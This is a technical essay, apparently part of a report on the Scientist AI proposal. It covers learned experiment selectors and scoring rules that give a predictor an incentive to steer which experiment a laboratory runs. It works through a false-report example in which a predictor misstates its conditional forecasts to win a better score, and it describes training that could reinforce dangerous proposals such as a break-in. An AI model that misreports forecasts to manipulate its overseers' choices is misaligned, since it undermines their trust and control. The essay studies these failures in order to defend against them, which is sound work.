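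The selection rule still limits what such a model can achieve, as long as the model doesn't control the whole list. If the laboratory always adds B, any other experiment must be expected to yield more than 0.531 bits to be chosen. The Zendo results suggest that a random generator can supply good competing candidates when experiments are simple. In a real laboratory, those candidates would probably have to come from scientists or a separately trained model. If a second model were used, people would have to check that the two models didn't share blind spots.

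Competition doesn't help when the proposer's favorite experiment is the most informative. A proposer could write a protocol that beats B and also orders equipment the experiment doesn't need, or sends data to an outside address. These extra steps would not change the score, so the laboratory could catch them only by asking the predictor separately what else the protocol would do.

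## What changes when the selection rule is learned

Much of the case for a harmless selector depends on a written formula that anyone can read. In the original Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed training a network to produce informative experiments directly, which people would then carry out. This experiment generator serves as both the candidate list and the selector, and it has no written formula to apply when it chooses an experiment.

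The proposal fits poorly with the 2026 design, in which Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into auditable code. The generator would make choices, and the reasons for them would be in its weights rather than in code.

### How the experiment generator learns

The generator would be a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which builds an object piece by piece and, once trained, produces each possible object with a probability proportional to a reward. Bengio and colleagues want it to produce experiments with higher expected information gain more often. If the reward is the expected gain in bits, the generator produces B about 95% of the time, A about 5% of the time, and never C.

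This is close to what the fixed rule does, but only because the list is short. Suppose the possible experiments are B and 1,000 others that are each as good as A. The fixed rule still picks B every time. The generator produces B less than 2% of the time, because the weak experiments' rewards total 29 bits, compared with 0.531 for B. Its designers could reward the cube of the gain instead, which would raise B's share to about 86%. They would have to choose the exponent carefully, because a low one wastes laboratory time on weak experiments and a high one brings back the problems of taking a maximum, such as favoring experiments that score well by mistake.

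To train the generator, the designers need the information gain of a huge number of experiments, and each one is expensive to compute. They therefore add a second network, the information-gain estimator, which reads a description of an experiment and returns an estimate of its gain. The Scientist AI produces the estimator's training examples in three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment, x.
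2. The Scientist AI samples a relevant theory, θ, from its posterior.
3. It samples a result, y, on the supposition that θ is correct and someone runs x.

The Scientist AI then supplies the probabilities for the estimator's target, which is

log₂ [ p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x) ]

The target compares the chance of the result under the sampled theory with its chance averaged over all theories. Suppose the three steps yield B, H1 and a positive result. The two chances are 0.9 and 0.5, so the target is 0.85 bits. If the result is negative instead, the chances are 0.1 and 0.5, and the target is −2.32 bits. Under H1, nine in ten results are positive, so the targets average 0.531 bits, which is B's expected information gain. A network that minimizes its squared error learns this average, so the estimator can learn the gain from single noisy examples without anyone computing the full sum for any experiment.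 Its estimates then serve as the reward for training the generator.

This training doesn't involve a laboratory, so it can correct errors in the estimator but not in the predictor. If the estimator overrates some type of experiment, the generator proposes that type more often, and the new examples lower the estimate. But if the predictor's overconfidence raises B's apparent gain to 0.919 bits, the estimator and the generator both learn the wrong value.

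### Why researchers train selectors

The main reason to learn the rule is to reduce computation. To compute an experiment's expected information gain, a program has to average over possible results, and for each result average again over all the hypotheses. With 1,000 simulated results and 1,000 hypotheses, one candidate experiment takes a million probability calculations, and 1,000 candidates take a billion. The program has to repeat this after every real result, because the probabilities of the hypotheses have changed. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds that the usual estimates from such nested averages are both biased and noisy.

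With a trained network, most of this computation happens in advance, during training. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the game Twenty Questions, where each question is a small experiment. BED-LLM, which estimates information gain again at every turn, took about 40 minutes per game, while the paper's trained selector took 39 seconds.

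The other reason is that the usual rule scores only one experiment at a time. A program can look further ahead by searching through possible sequences of experiments, but the computation required multiplies with each step. Training can instead reward a network for the information gained from a whole sequence.

### Networks that score candidates

The smallest change keeps the candidate list and replaces only the formula. MetaBO, which Volpp and colleagues published in 2020, did this for Bayesian optimization. Its network scores the candidates and is trained by reinforcement learning on many practice searches, with a reward when they go well. In 2023, Maraval and colleagues extended the idea with neural acquisition processes. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) describes these as training the predictive model and the selection rule together in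 one network, with an extra training signal that keeps the predictions sensible.

A recent successor, *IQS-BO* (Geminiani and Klein, 2026), doesn't use reinforcement learning. It trains a network on artificial functions, so the right answers are known. The network is given a few measurements of each function and learns to predict the probability that each of a set of candidates has the highest value. Ordinary code then picks the most probable candidate. On problems with 3 to 200 settings, this method matched or beat standard optimization methods and earlier learned ones. When it chose experiments in batches, it proposed them 10 to 1,000 times faster than the standard methods.

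The difference in training matters for the question of goals. MetaBO's network is rewarded when its choices lead to good results in a simulated search. In IQS-BO, the right answer is fixed before the network responds, and the network can't change it. The network is a small predictor of which candidate is best, and one line of code still makes the choice. The information-gain estimator in the Scientist AI design is similar, and so is *α-PFN* (2026), which trains a network to replace the computationally demanding calculation behind an information-based rule. The generator goes further than these predictors because it is trained on a reward for what it proposes.

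### Policies for whole sequences

Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the scoring step. It trains a policy, a network that reads the record of experiments so far and outputs the next one. The method relies on the fact that the expected gains of successive experiments add up to the total gain from start to finish, so a program can score a whole sequence at once. It draws a hypothesis θ₀ to play the truth, simulates a record h of experiments and results under it, and draws L other hypotheses as decoys. The score is

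log₂ [ (L + 1) · p(h | θ₀) / Σ p(h | θₗ) ]

where the sum covers θ₀ and all the decoys. A sequence scores well if its results fit the true hypothesis much better than they fit the decoys. On average, the score is never more than the true information gain, and it approaches the gain as L grows. It also has a ceiling of log₂(L + 1), so with 1,000 decoys a policy gets no credit for learning more than about 10 bits.

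Blau and colleagues turned this into reinforcement learning in 2022 by splitting the score into a reward for each experiment. Later work has mostly loosened the method's restrictions. *Step-DAD* (2025) refines the policy during the real experiment, whereas the original method keeps it fixed once the experiment begins. *JADAI* (2025) trains the policy together with a network that infers the hypothesis from the data.

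Kriz and colleagues applied the approach to language models by training Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to reason about which question to ask next in Twenty Questions. Its reward was the question's expected information gain over a fixed set of 200 animals, with GPT-5 estimating how likely each answer was for each animal. The trained model identified 43.3% of the test animals within 20 questions. When they instead rewarded the information gained from the answer actually given in the simulated game, the model identified 34.0%, probably because luck made that reward noisier.

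They also tested whether a longer horizon changes what a model learns. In a simulated diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests, most tests work in only one of three contexts. One test reveals the context but nothing about the disease. A model rewarded for the next test alone learned to ignore this context test, while a model rewarded over two tests learned to start with it almost every time.

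| Tests used | Correct diagnoses, one-test reward | Correct diagnoses, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

Each column comes from a single training run, but the final gap is large enough that the pattern is hard to dismiss. The context test resembles option D, the better detector, and nobody wrote a preference for it into the reward. In open-ended Twenty Questions, the same change helped much less, adding about 0.01 nats per question over the next three questions.

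### Rewards for simulated consequences

The argument that a predictor has no stake in outcomes does not apply to these selectors. Consequence-invariant training forbids any signal that favors a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of using its answers. The experiment generator is rewarded for the information its experiments would provide if someone ran them, which is a predicted consequence of using its output. The generator would therefore fail the 2026 requirement if it applied to generators, but it covers only the predictor, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

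The safety bound weakens for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad, the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors, to be small because no training signal favors them. But a selector is trained to gain information. This is usually harmless, but when the most informative experiments are also the most dangerous, as when they involve large doses or another laboratory's sealed data, the reward favors dangerous selectors without anyone intending it.

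Defenders of the design can reply that all of this happens inside a computer. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast an agent that changes the world to raise its reward with a system that changes only its own parameters, using a fixed dataset and no outside feedback. The generator would learn similarly. Its reward would never rise because a real laboratory accepted a proposal, so it couldn't learn by trial and error which descriptions persuade real staff. The reward would also cover only one experiment at a time, so the generator would have no reason to keep the laboratory open.

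This reply is strong, and it distinguishes the generator from a system that learns while deployed, but how much it proves depends on what the simulation contains. A simulation of coin flips contains nobody to deceive and nothing to steal. The Scientist AI, however, would be able to forecast almost anything, including what people do. If it correctly forecasts that breaking into a rival's computers would settle H1, a generator that can describe the break-in will score 0.919 bits for proposing it, and training will make that proposal more common even though no real break-in has happened. The guardrail would then have to catch the proposal.

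People train selectors in simulation because they expect the training to carry over to reality. The model that Kriz and colleagues trained on animals also did better than the untrained model at identifying plants and countries. After similar training on lists of diseases, another copy asked better questions in simulated medical consultations, although the gains were small enough that chance could explain them (in dermatology, correct diagnoses rose from 90.5% to 94.7%). A habit rewarded in simulation can therefore appear elsewhere, whether or not anyone rewards it there.

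Bengio and colleagues considered whether their system might resemble a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulated world. They argued that the Scientist AI differs from such an agent because it has no explicit reward signal, considers many hypotheses at once, has no lasting memory, and answers all kinds of questions instead of only looking for actions that reach a goal. Their argument was about the predictor, which it describes fairly. The generator has an explicit reward and answers only one kind of question, namely which action would reduce uncertainty.

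### When the network learns something close to information

A written rule for choosing experiments computes information gain, though perhaps from bad forecasts. If a trained network replaces that rule, it computes whatever earned reward during training, which may differ from information gain once conditions change.

Kriz and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case. They trained one model with a set of 100 mammals and another with 100 animals of all kinds, then had both identify animals of all kinds by asking questions. "Is it a mammal?" is one of the best opening questions in that game, but it was useless in the first model's training because the answer was always yes. The first model solved 16.7% of games and the second 41.3%. The first model did worse even when the answer was a mammal.

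A written rule whose hypotheses covered only mammals would also give that question a score of zero. But once someone added birds and fish to those hypotheses, the rule's next choice would change, whereas the trained model has to be retrained.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make trained policies less rigid. Its network accepts a scientist's prior beliefs, or data from earlier runs of the experiment, as extra input. The researchers found that adding this input can make the choices worse even when the input is good, so they also trained a filter to discard whatever conflicts with the results so far. With reliable input, the network gained information faster in the early rounds, and with misleading input it performed about as well as with none. This is a useful improvement, but the filter adds another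 learned judgment that nobody can read.

The reward itself can be a proxy. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, and in an earlier one called ALINE on which they built it, a second network infers the hypothesis from the results. The policy's reward for each experiment is

R = log₂ q(truth, after) − log₂ q(truth, before)

where q is the probability that this second network gives to the true hypothesis. The simulation supplies the truth, so overconfidence doesn't pay. If the network moved to 0.99 after each result of B when it should have moved to 0.9, the average reward would drop from 0.531 bits to 0.323.

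An underconfident inference network causes a different problem. Suppose the laboratory has the better detector, so that B's result should move the probability to 0.99 or 0.01. The inference network was rarely trained on such clean data and moves the probability only to 0.7 or 0.3. The average reward is then 0.473 bits, less than the 0.531 bits from B with the old detector, so the policy learns to avoid the better instrument and choose experiments that the inference network can interpret. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) notes that developers often train the inference network alone first, so that the rewards are reliable by the time the policy starts to learn from them. This reduces the problem, but less so in unfamiliar conditions.

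The same paper reports that ALINE often chooses poorly under strict constraints. This matters because removing dangerous experiments from the candidate list is one of the simplest safety measures. A written rule can still work with a shorter list, since it just scores the remaining experiments, but a policy that learned its plans with the full list may start a sequence that it can no longer finish. A laboratory that restricts its system for safety could therefore get worse scientific results and be tempted to lift the restriction.

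### What an auditor can still read

The training code for a learned selector specifies an aim through the formula for R, which anyone can read, just as they can read the fixed rule. An auditor who reads the formula knows what the developers rewarded, but still has to find out separately what the network learned.

In practice, that means studying its choices. Cang had to do this with GPT-6.1-Sol, one of the two language models that searched for a hidden peak in an unknown equation, because the instructions gave it no selection rule. Cang compared the model's choices with its own candidate equations and found that it typically measured at points where the disagreement between the leading equations was 92% of the largest available, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol was behaving much like a known rule, but discovering that took an analysis of hundreds of rounds, and the answer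 might differ on another task.

Developers can also keep the predictions fixed and change only the selection rule. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* pairs the same predictive network first with a learned policy and then with a standard formula, so any difference in performance must come from the rule. A laboratory could run the same test before giving up a readable formula for a learned one, and keep the formula if the difference is small.

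Another option is to let a machine find the rule but require it to be written as code. In *FunBO*, Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new selection rules for Bayesian optimization as short programs, which they tested on a set of example functions. The best programs outperformed well-known general-purpose rules, including on kinds of function not used in the search, and were competitive with rules tailored to a particular kind of function. The group published every formula it found.

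Such a formula is much easier to audit than a network. An auditor can work out its scores for A, B and C by hand, change a term, and see how the scores change. But while expected information gain was derived from a definition of uncertainty, a search keeps a formula because it did well on the test functions, and there may be no better explanation for why it includes a particular term. If the test functions all reward large settings, the formula may favor large settings for that reason alone, though an auditor could notice the preference by reading the formula.

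### An explicit rule against prompted models

The October 2026 study *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* gives some evidence that learned judgment does not choose better experiments than a written rule, at least for models not trained to choose experiments. This makes giving up the written rule harder to justify.

Its three datasets come from real biology. Tahoe records how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, DepMap records which genes cancer cells need to survive, and the GWAS Catalog links genetic variants to human traits. In each test case, the system sees a hypothesis, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene," and 16 related experiments whose results are hidden. It then chooses which results to reveal, one at a time.

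The explicit rule used probabilities from Ibis0, a language model trained to give well-calibrated forecasts. To score a candidate, the program first used Ibis0 to estimate how likely the experiment was to support the specific claim it tested. It then obtained one imagined result for each possibility and used Ibis0 to estimate how each result would change the probability of the main hypothesis. This took five model calls per candidate, or 80 for a full list. In one version the imagined results came from a second trained model, and in the other they came from real examples in the training data. The comparisons were random choice and four models that directly named the most informative candidate: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Ibis0 itself, and Qwen3, the model from which the researchers built Ibis0.

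| How the system chose | Information from the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Explicit rule with simulated results | 0.155 bits |
| Explicit rule with results from training data | 0.131 bits |
| Best prompted model | 0.062 bits |
| Random choice | 0.023 bits |

The better version of the rule had the 2.5-fold advantage over the best prompted frontier model. Its lead was largest on GWAS and DepMap, and the statistical tie was on Tahoe.

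The figure of 2.5 probably overstates the explicit rule's advantage. The researchers measured every method's information gain with a version of Ibis0, and the rule chose experiments expected to change much the same beliefs that this measure used. That version also overreacts to evidence, and the researchers estimate that its updates should be about 40% as large as they are. A second measure, the probability given to the correct answer, is harder to inflate because a large update in the wrong direction lowers the score. On that measure, the rule needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but beat Claude Opus 5 only slightly. The prompted models also had no training for the task, and newer ones have appeared since.

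The trained selector built by Kriz and colleagues beat BED-LLM, which uses a written information rule, on most subjects, but better probabilities may explain the result. BED-LLM took its probabilities from a small language model with no training in forecasting, while the trained selector had learned from GPT-5's estimates. In the biology study, the written rule worked with a model trained to forecast well. Both results fit the view that good probabilities matter most, and that a written rule does well when it has them. Neither study compares a trained selector with a written rule that has equally good probabilities, which is the comparison a laboratory would most want.

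For a system built around a strong predictor, the scientific case for a learned selector is therefore weaker than it looks. Its remaining advantage is speed, which matters less in a laboratory than in a conversation. BED-LLM takes 40 minutes to play a game of up to 20 questions, or at least two minutes per question. That is far too slow for a doctor with a patient waiting, but a group whose next experiment will take a week would hardly notice it.

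Bengio and colleagues turned to a generator because nobody can list all possible experiments, but that problem doesn't require a learned final choice either. The generator could suggest 20 experiments, and ordinary code could compute the expected information gain of each from the predictor's probabilities and pick the highest. The code would run this slow calculation 20 times instead of millions, and it would give a low score to any worthless experiment the generator had learned to suggest. Like any other proposer, the generator could still leave experiments out.

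## Whether scoring rewards forecasts that steer the choice

Code that picks the best of 20 suggested experiments still depends on honest probabilities from the predictor. Designers can get these by training the predictor on a fixed dataset or by continuing to score it on new results, which is how people usually judge forecasters. But if the forecasts also determine which experiment the laboratory runs, scoring on new results can reward the predictor for changing that choice, even if its designers wanted only accuracy.

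The standard way to score forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. One example is log loss, which equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the result that occurred. A forecast of 0.5 gets a loss of 1 bit whatever happens, while a forecast of 0.99 gets a loss of 0.0145 bits if it is right and 6.64 bits if it is wrong. The theory of these rules mostly assumes that forecasters can't influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956 and show what goes wrong without it.

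### A better score from a worse experiment

In the running example, honest reports lead the selector to B. The overall chance of a positive result from B is 0.5, so the predictor's expected loss is 1 bit. If the laboratory ran C, the expected loss would be 0.08 bits. A predictor that maximizes its score therefore does better if the selector picks C, and the table shows a false report that leads the selector to do so.

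| Experiment | Honest report (under H1, under H2) | False report (under H1, under H2) | Overall chance of a positive result in both reports | Information gain according to the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| C | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.010 bits |

The false report leaves every overall forecast honest. The laboratory can't observe directly whether H1 or H2 is true, so it can score only the overall forecast after one run. C comes out positive 99% of the time, just as forecast. Anyone who compared this predictor's record with an honest predictor's would prefer the dishonest one. The laboratory learns nothing from C, but a positive result still moves its probability for H1 from 0.5 to 0.505, and the occasional negative result makes it rule out H1 by mistake.

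This conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. The expected log loss of an honest forecast equals the uncertainty about the result, and an experiment can't provide more information about the hypotheses than that. B's 1 bit of loss consists of 0.531 bits of information and 0.469 bits of noise. Any experiment expected to yield half a bit of information gives an honest predictor an expected loss of at least half a bit, so the experiments that the selector values most worsen the predictor's score.

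Training could reach the false report gradually, without any planning by the predictor. Suppose the selector picks each experiment with probability proportional to its reported gain. Changing only C's numbers gives C a 1.8% chance of being picked and lowers the expected loss from 1 bit to 0.984. Then changing B's numbers to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.941. Each change improves the score, so training that rewards the score can reinforce each one.

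### What economists proved about decisions

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in 2010. In their example, a decision maker picks the option with the best chance of success. The first option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. An expert who reports both honestly has an expected loss of 1 bit. If the expert reports 0.2 for the first option, the decision maker picks the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.81 bits. According to Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, they proved from this that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker with one expert can't both rely on honest forecasts and always take the best option.

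Boeken and colleagues give an example from traffic. A forecaster who finds one highway hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers then take another road, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that the jam forecast was false.

Scoring can also reward an expert for steering the choice toward an option that other people have misjudged. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company that uses a market to choose between investing in solar and wind power. The market rewards experts for improving on the previous forecast. It currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will invest in wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the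 report left the wind forecast unchanged. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to invest in solar and expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

One solution is to pay the expert for good outcomes. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that this amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. The expert then recommends the best option and can also have a strict incentive to reveal that option's expected value. But the paper proves that the payment can't strictly reward honesty about the rest of the forecast, such as the probability of a particular outcome, without undermining the incentive to recommend the best option.

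Giving shares to a human consultant makes sense, but it defeats the purpose of a disinterested predictor. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be rewarding the predictor for information gained, which would give it the selector's goal.

### Giving every experiment a chance

Chen and colleagues found a remedy that keeps the reward for accuracy. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection and divides each score by that chance. If R(x) is the probability of running experiment x, and S(x) is the expected score of the forecast for x, the total expected score is

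Σ R(x) · [S(x) / R(x)] = Σ S(x)

The selection probabilities cancel, so the predictor can't improve its score by changing them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions, students will neglect the others. But if the assistant might grade any question, and divides the points by the chance of grading it, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant graded everything.

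In the running example, the laboratory could run the top-ranked experiment 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The expected weighted loss is then 1 bit for A, 1 bit for B and 0.08 bits for C, or 2.08 bits in total. This total is the same whether B or C is ranked first, so the false report no longer gains anything.

It doesn't lose anything either, because its overall forecasts are still honest. Weighting the scores removes the reward for steering but doesn't test the forecasts under each hypothesis, which the selector uses. The laboratory could test these by running the selected experiment twice and scoring a forecast for the pair of results, calculated from those same forecasts. Two runs of B should agree 82% of the time, because the same hypothesis is true for both, but the false report implies that they agree only half the time. Whenever the laboratory tested B this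 way, the false report would therefore lose 0.32 bits more than the 1.68 bits that an honest forecast would lose.

Here, the random experiments reduce average information per round only slightly, from 0.531 bits to 0.521, or about 2%. But they make the scores noisier. When C runs as one of the 1% choices, a negative result produces a loss of 664 bits, because the laboratory multiplies the original 6.64 bits by 100. Hudson notes that very small selection probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

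A more serious drawback is that every option must have a chance of being chosen, including the worst. Chen and colleagues prove that a score cannot strictly reward honesty about all the options without this requirement, and they acknowledge that people may not believe a decision maker who promises to take a bad option at random. If the candidate list contained a dangerous dose or a break-in at another laboratory, the software would occasionally have to choose it. The remedy is therefore reasonable only if every experiment on the list is acceptable. It is also impractical for a machine with 10 trillion possible combinations of settings, since nearly all of them would never be run.

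Researchers have used the method to train software as well as to pay people. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trains learning agents with scores weighted in this way. It sets the score to zero for any action that has no chance of being selected, so the formula also covers a selector that always takes the top option. But such a selector still never tests the forecasts for the other options.

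### Scoring against what was achievable

Another approach is to stop penalizing a predictor for noise it couldn't have avoided. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of this unavoidable loss from the score. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero for both B and C, so switching to C brings no advantage. For a result that is either positive or negative, they estimate the penalty as

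(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where f is the forecast chance of a positive result, n is the number of runs, and p̂ is the share that came out positive. The second term removes the gap that luck alone would produce on average. If B came out positive in 6 of 10 runs, a forecast of 0.5 would get 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017, which means that the forecast was closer than luck would usually allow. This works without random choices but needs at least two runs of the selected experiment, and it gives no reason to be honest about experiments that never run.

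Hudson instead has two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the scores add up to zero. If two predictors both forecast honestly, each one's expected score is zero whether B or C is chosen. Hudson proves that, with suitable rules for combining the forecasts, the decision maker can then always choose the best option. No other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike achieves this.

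The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Otherwise, a predictor could gain by steering the choice toward an experiment its rival had misjudged, as the expert did with solar power. The theorem also applies only to decision makers who rank options by their forecast outcomes. An information-seeking selector doesn't rank them this way, since A and B have the same overall forecast of 0.5 but very different information gains. For the theorem to apply, a laboratory would have to include something like the paired runs among the outcomes.

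### When a forecast changes the event

So far the forecast has affected which experiment runs, but not its result. In performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020, a forecast changes the event it is about. For example, a published forecast of high inflation can change how people spend, and so change inflation. The idea is much older than the term, and the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) starts from work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s.

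Boeken and colleagues call a forecast F correct if it matches the probabilities that its own release produces:

F = P(Y | do(F))

Here Y is the event, and do(F) means releasing F. Sometimes several forecasts pass this test, as in the random walk, where every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 was accurate once released. Sometimes none does. For example, suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave exceeds 1/2, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 1/2 then leads the government to prevent the wave, while a lower forecast lets the wave happen.

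Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, nevertheless proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how forecasts influence events. Boeken and colleagues require each forecast to match the probabilities it produces, while Perdomo uses outcome indistinguishability, which only requires forecasts to pass a chosen set of statistical tests. Perdomo also shows that forecasts that are accurate in this second sense are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors may forecast an illness in order to prevent it, so the most useful forecast is one that doesn't come true.

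Proper scoring rules give honest forecasters better scores when events are more predictable. If a forecast can influence the event, the score therefore rewards making the event more certain, which may mean a reliably bad outcome instead of an uncertain good one.

### Forecasts for "if the laboratory runs B"

An experiment selector asks for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a positive result if the laboratory runs B. These forecasts are much less likely to be self-fulfilling. A forecast may affect whether the laboratory runs B, but it is already conditional on B running, and the prediction doesn't affect the chemical reaction itself. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can correctly predict a wave without distancing and no wave with it, whichever policy the government then picks. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning works in general if the forecast affects the result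 only by influencing which action is taken.

A forecast can also affect the result through the laboratory staff. Suppose that when the forecast is above 0.55, they rerun B after a negative result and report only the second result. The chance of a reported positive result would then rise from 0.9 to 0.99 under H1 and from 0.1 to 0.19 under H2, which makes it 0.59 overall. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 are therefore both accurate, since only the second leads the staff to rerun B. The higher forecast has a slightly lower expected loss (0.98 bits rather than 1). The laboratory can prevent this by hiding the forecast from the people who run and record the experiment. Hiding it from patients also matters when their expectations affect how they respond to a drug.

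Vague descriptions can also make self-fulfilling forecasts possible again. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying the meals. The predictor could say that the professor won't enjoy the food at one of them, which could lead the professor to order something cheap there and make the forecast come true. "Run B" has the same problem if it doesn't specify the dose or stopping time. Full descriptions make the list of experiments enormous, but Hudson proves that competing predictors can search it by repeatedly choosing between halves, so ten trillion experiments would take about 44 comparisons.

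How the results are described also matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives an example in which merging "meets target" with "exceeds target" doesn't affect the decision, but merging minor with major failures does. If a laboratory asks only whether a result will be positive, "negative" might include a burst vessel. When an option isn't chosen, the decision maker may never notice such an omission, because nobody sees how that option would have turned out.

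### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Conditional forecasts are little help when the question is about what people will do after reading the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle for such questions. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated process scores it after the event. In all other rounds, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no score. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

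Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, a published forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, and a network scored on published forecasts could have learned to give it. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if its forecasts weren't published.

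That is a drawback for an investor but an advantage for someone who wants warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want forecasts that people will then prevent from coming true. An oracle provides such forecasts if it predicts what would happen without its warning.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain why the design is safe. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens in the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. This holds only if the automated scoring is secure. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that when an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.

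They also point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. For experiments, this leads back to random choice, because the selector can't use the forecasts for A, B and C when they are hidden, so something else has to pick. If the laboratory hides the forecasts in 3% of rounds and then picks at random, each experiment has a 1% chance of producing a score. The scores need no weights because the chances are equal, and the average information per round is again 0.521 bits. But the laboratory gets a score in only 3% of rounds, while the method of Chen and colleagues uses every round.

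*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the hidden answers exist only in the system's planning model. No real answers have to be hidden, but the planning model has to be accurate about what would happen.

### Which training creates the incentive

A laboratory can retrain a predictor on the result of experiment B without rewarding it for steering the choice of experiment. In ordinary supervised training, the update takes that choice as given and moves the forecast for B toward the observed result. It doesn't compare B's loss with the loss that C would have produced. Training rewards steering when it gives a forecast credit for affecting which experiment ran, or when it compares whole predictors by their average scores in use.

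| How people train or select the predictor | Does steering improve the score? |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of past results | No |
| On each new result, treating the choice of experiment as given | No, but forecasts for experiments that don't run go uncorrected |
| By reinforcement learning on the score of whichever experiment runs | Yes |
| By keeping the version with the best record in use | Yes |
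| On experiments with some random choice and weighted scores | No |
| Only on answers that nobody read | No, if the scoring is secure |

Keeping the predictor with the best score can reward steering even if nobody programs such a reward, which makes the problem easy to overlook. If a laboratory tried 20 predictors for a year and kept the one with the lowest loss, it would tend to keep one whose errors happened to favor experiments with easily predicted results. Hudson warns that competition between companies could have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, which rules out choosing a version by its results in use.

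A predictor might still steer the choice after the reward for steering is removed, and Hudson lists two ways this could happen. The predictor might contain an inner optimizer that picks answers for their expected scores. Or it might learn from historical data to seek good scores in general, and continue to do so in a setting where its answers have effects. Both are possibilities that haven't been observed.

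Hudson observed steering when training rewarded it directly. In a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, networks received credit for the effect of their forecasts on the decision. They became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision maker's results also leveled off earlier and lower than with competing predictors. In a second test, Hudson stopped rewarding steering in a network that had already learned it. The steering decreased, but more slowly and by less than when Hudson trained the network to compete against a slightly different version of itself.

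## Retraining on data the system helped to select

A laboratory that runs experiment B will usually want its next predictor, Q₂, to learn from the result. The first predictor, Q₁, was trained on data D₁. Its forecasts lead the selector to choose B, the laboratory adds B's result to D₁ to make D₂, and the developers train Q₂ on D₂. After ten rounds, earlier predictors have influenced much of the data. If anything in this process favors predictors because of the data they bring in, a goal could develop over the rounds even though no single training run contains one.

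Bengio and colleagues argue that Q₁ gains nothing from a forecast that would attract easier data, as long as developers keep to the rules of consequence-invariant training. Under those rules, B's result can enter only a later run, as an ordinary record. Their causal model likewise excludes any world in which a predictor's released answers helped to cause its own training data.

The ban on choosing predictors by their results in use is probably the hardest rule to keep over many rounds, because developers routinely break it in ordinary engineering. They try several versions in the field and keep the one that did best. They adjust settings from round to round, such as how strongly each example changes the network, and judge the settings by results in use. Many systems also update online, after every new result, so the dataset is never fixed and a predictor's morning forecast can affect the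 data it learns from that afternoon.

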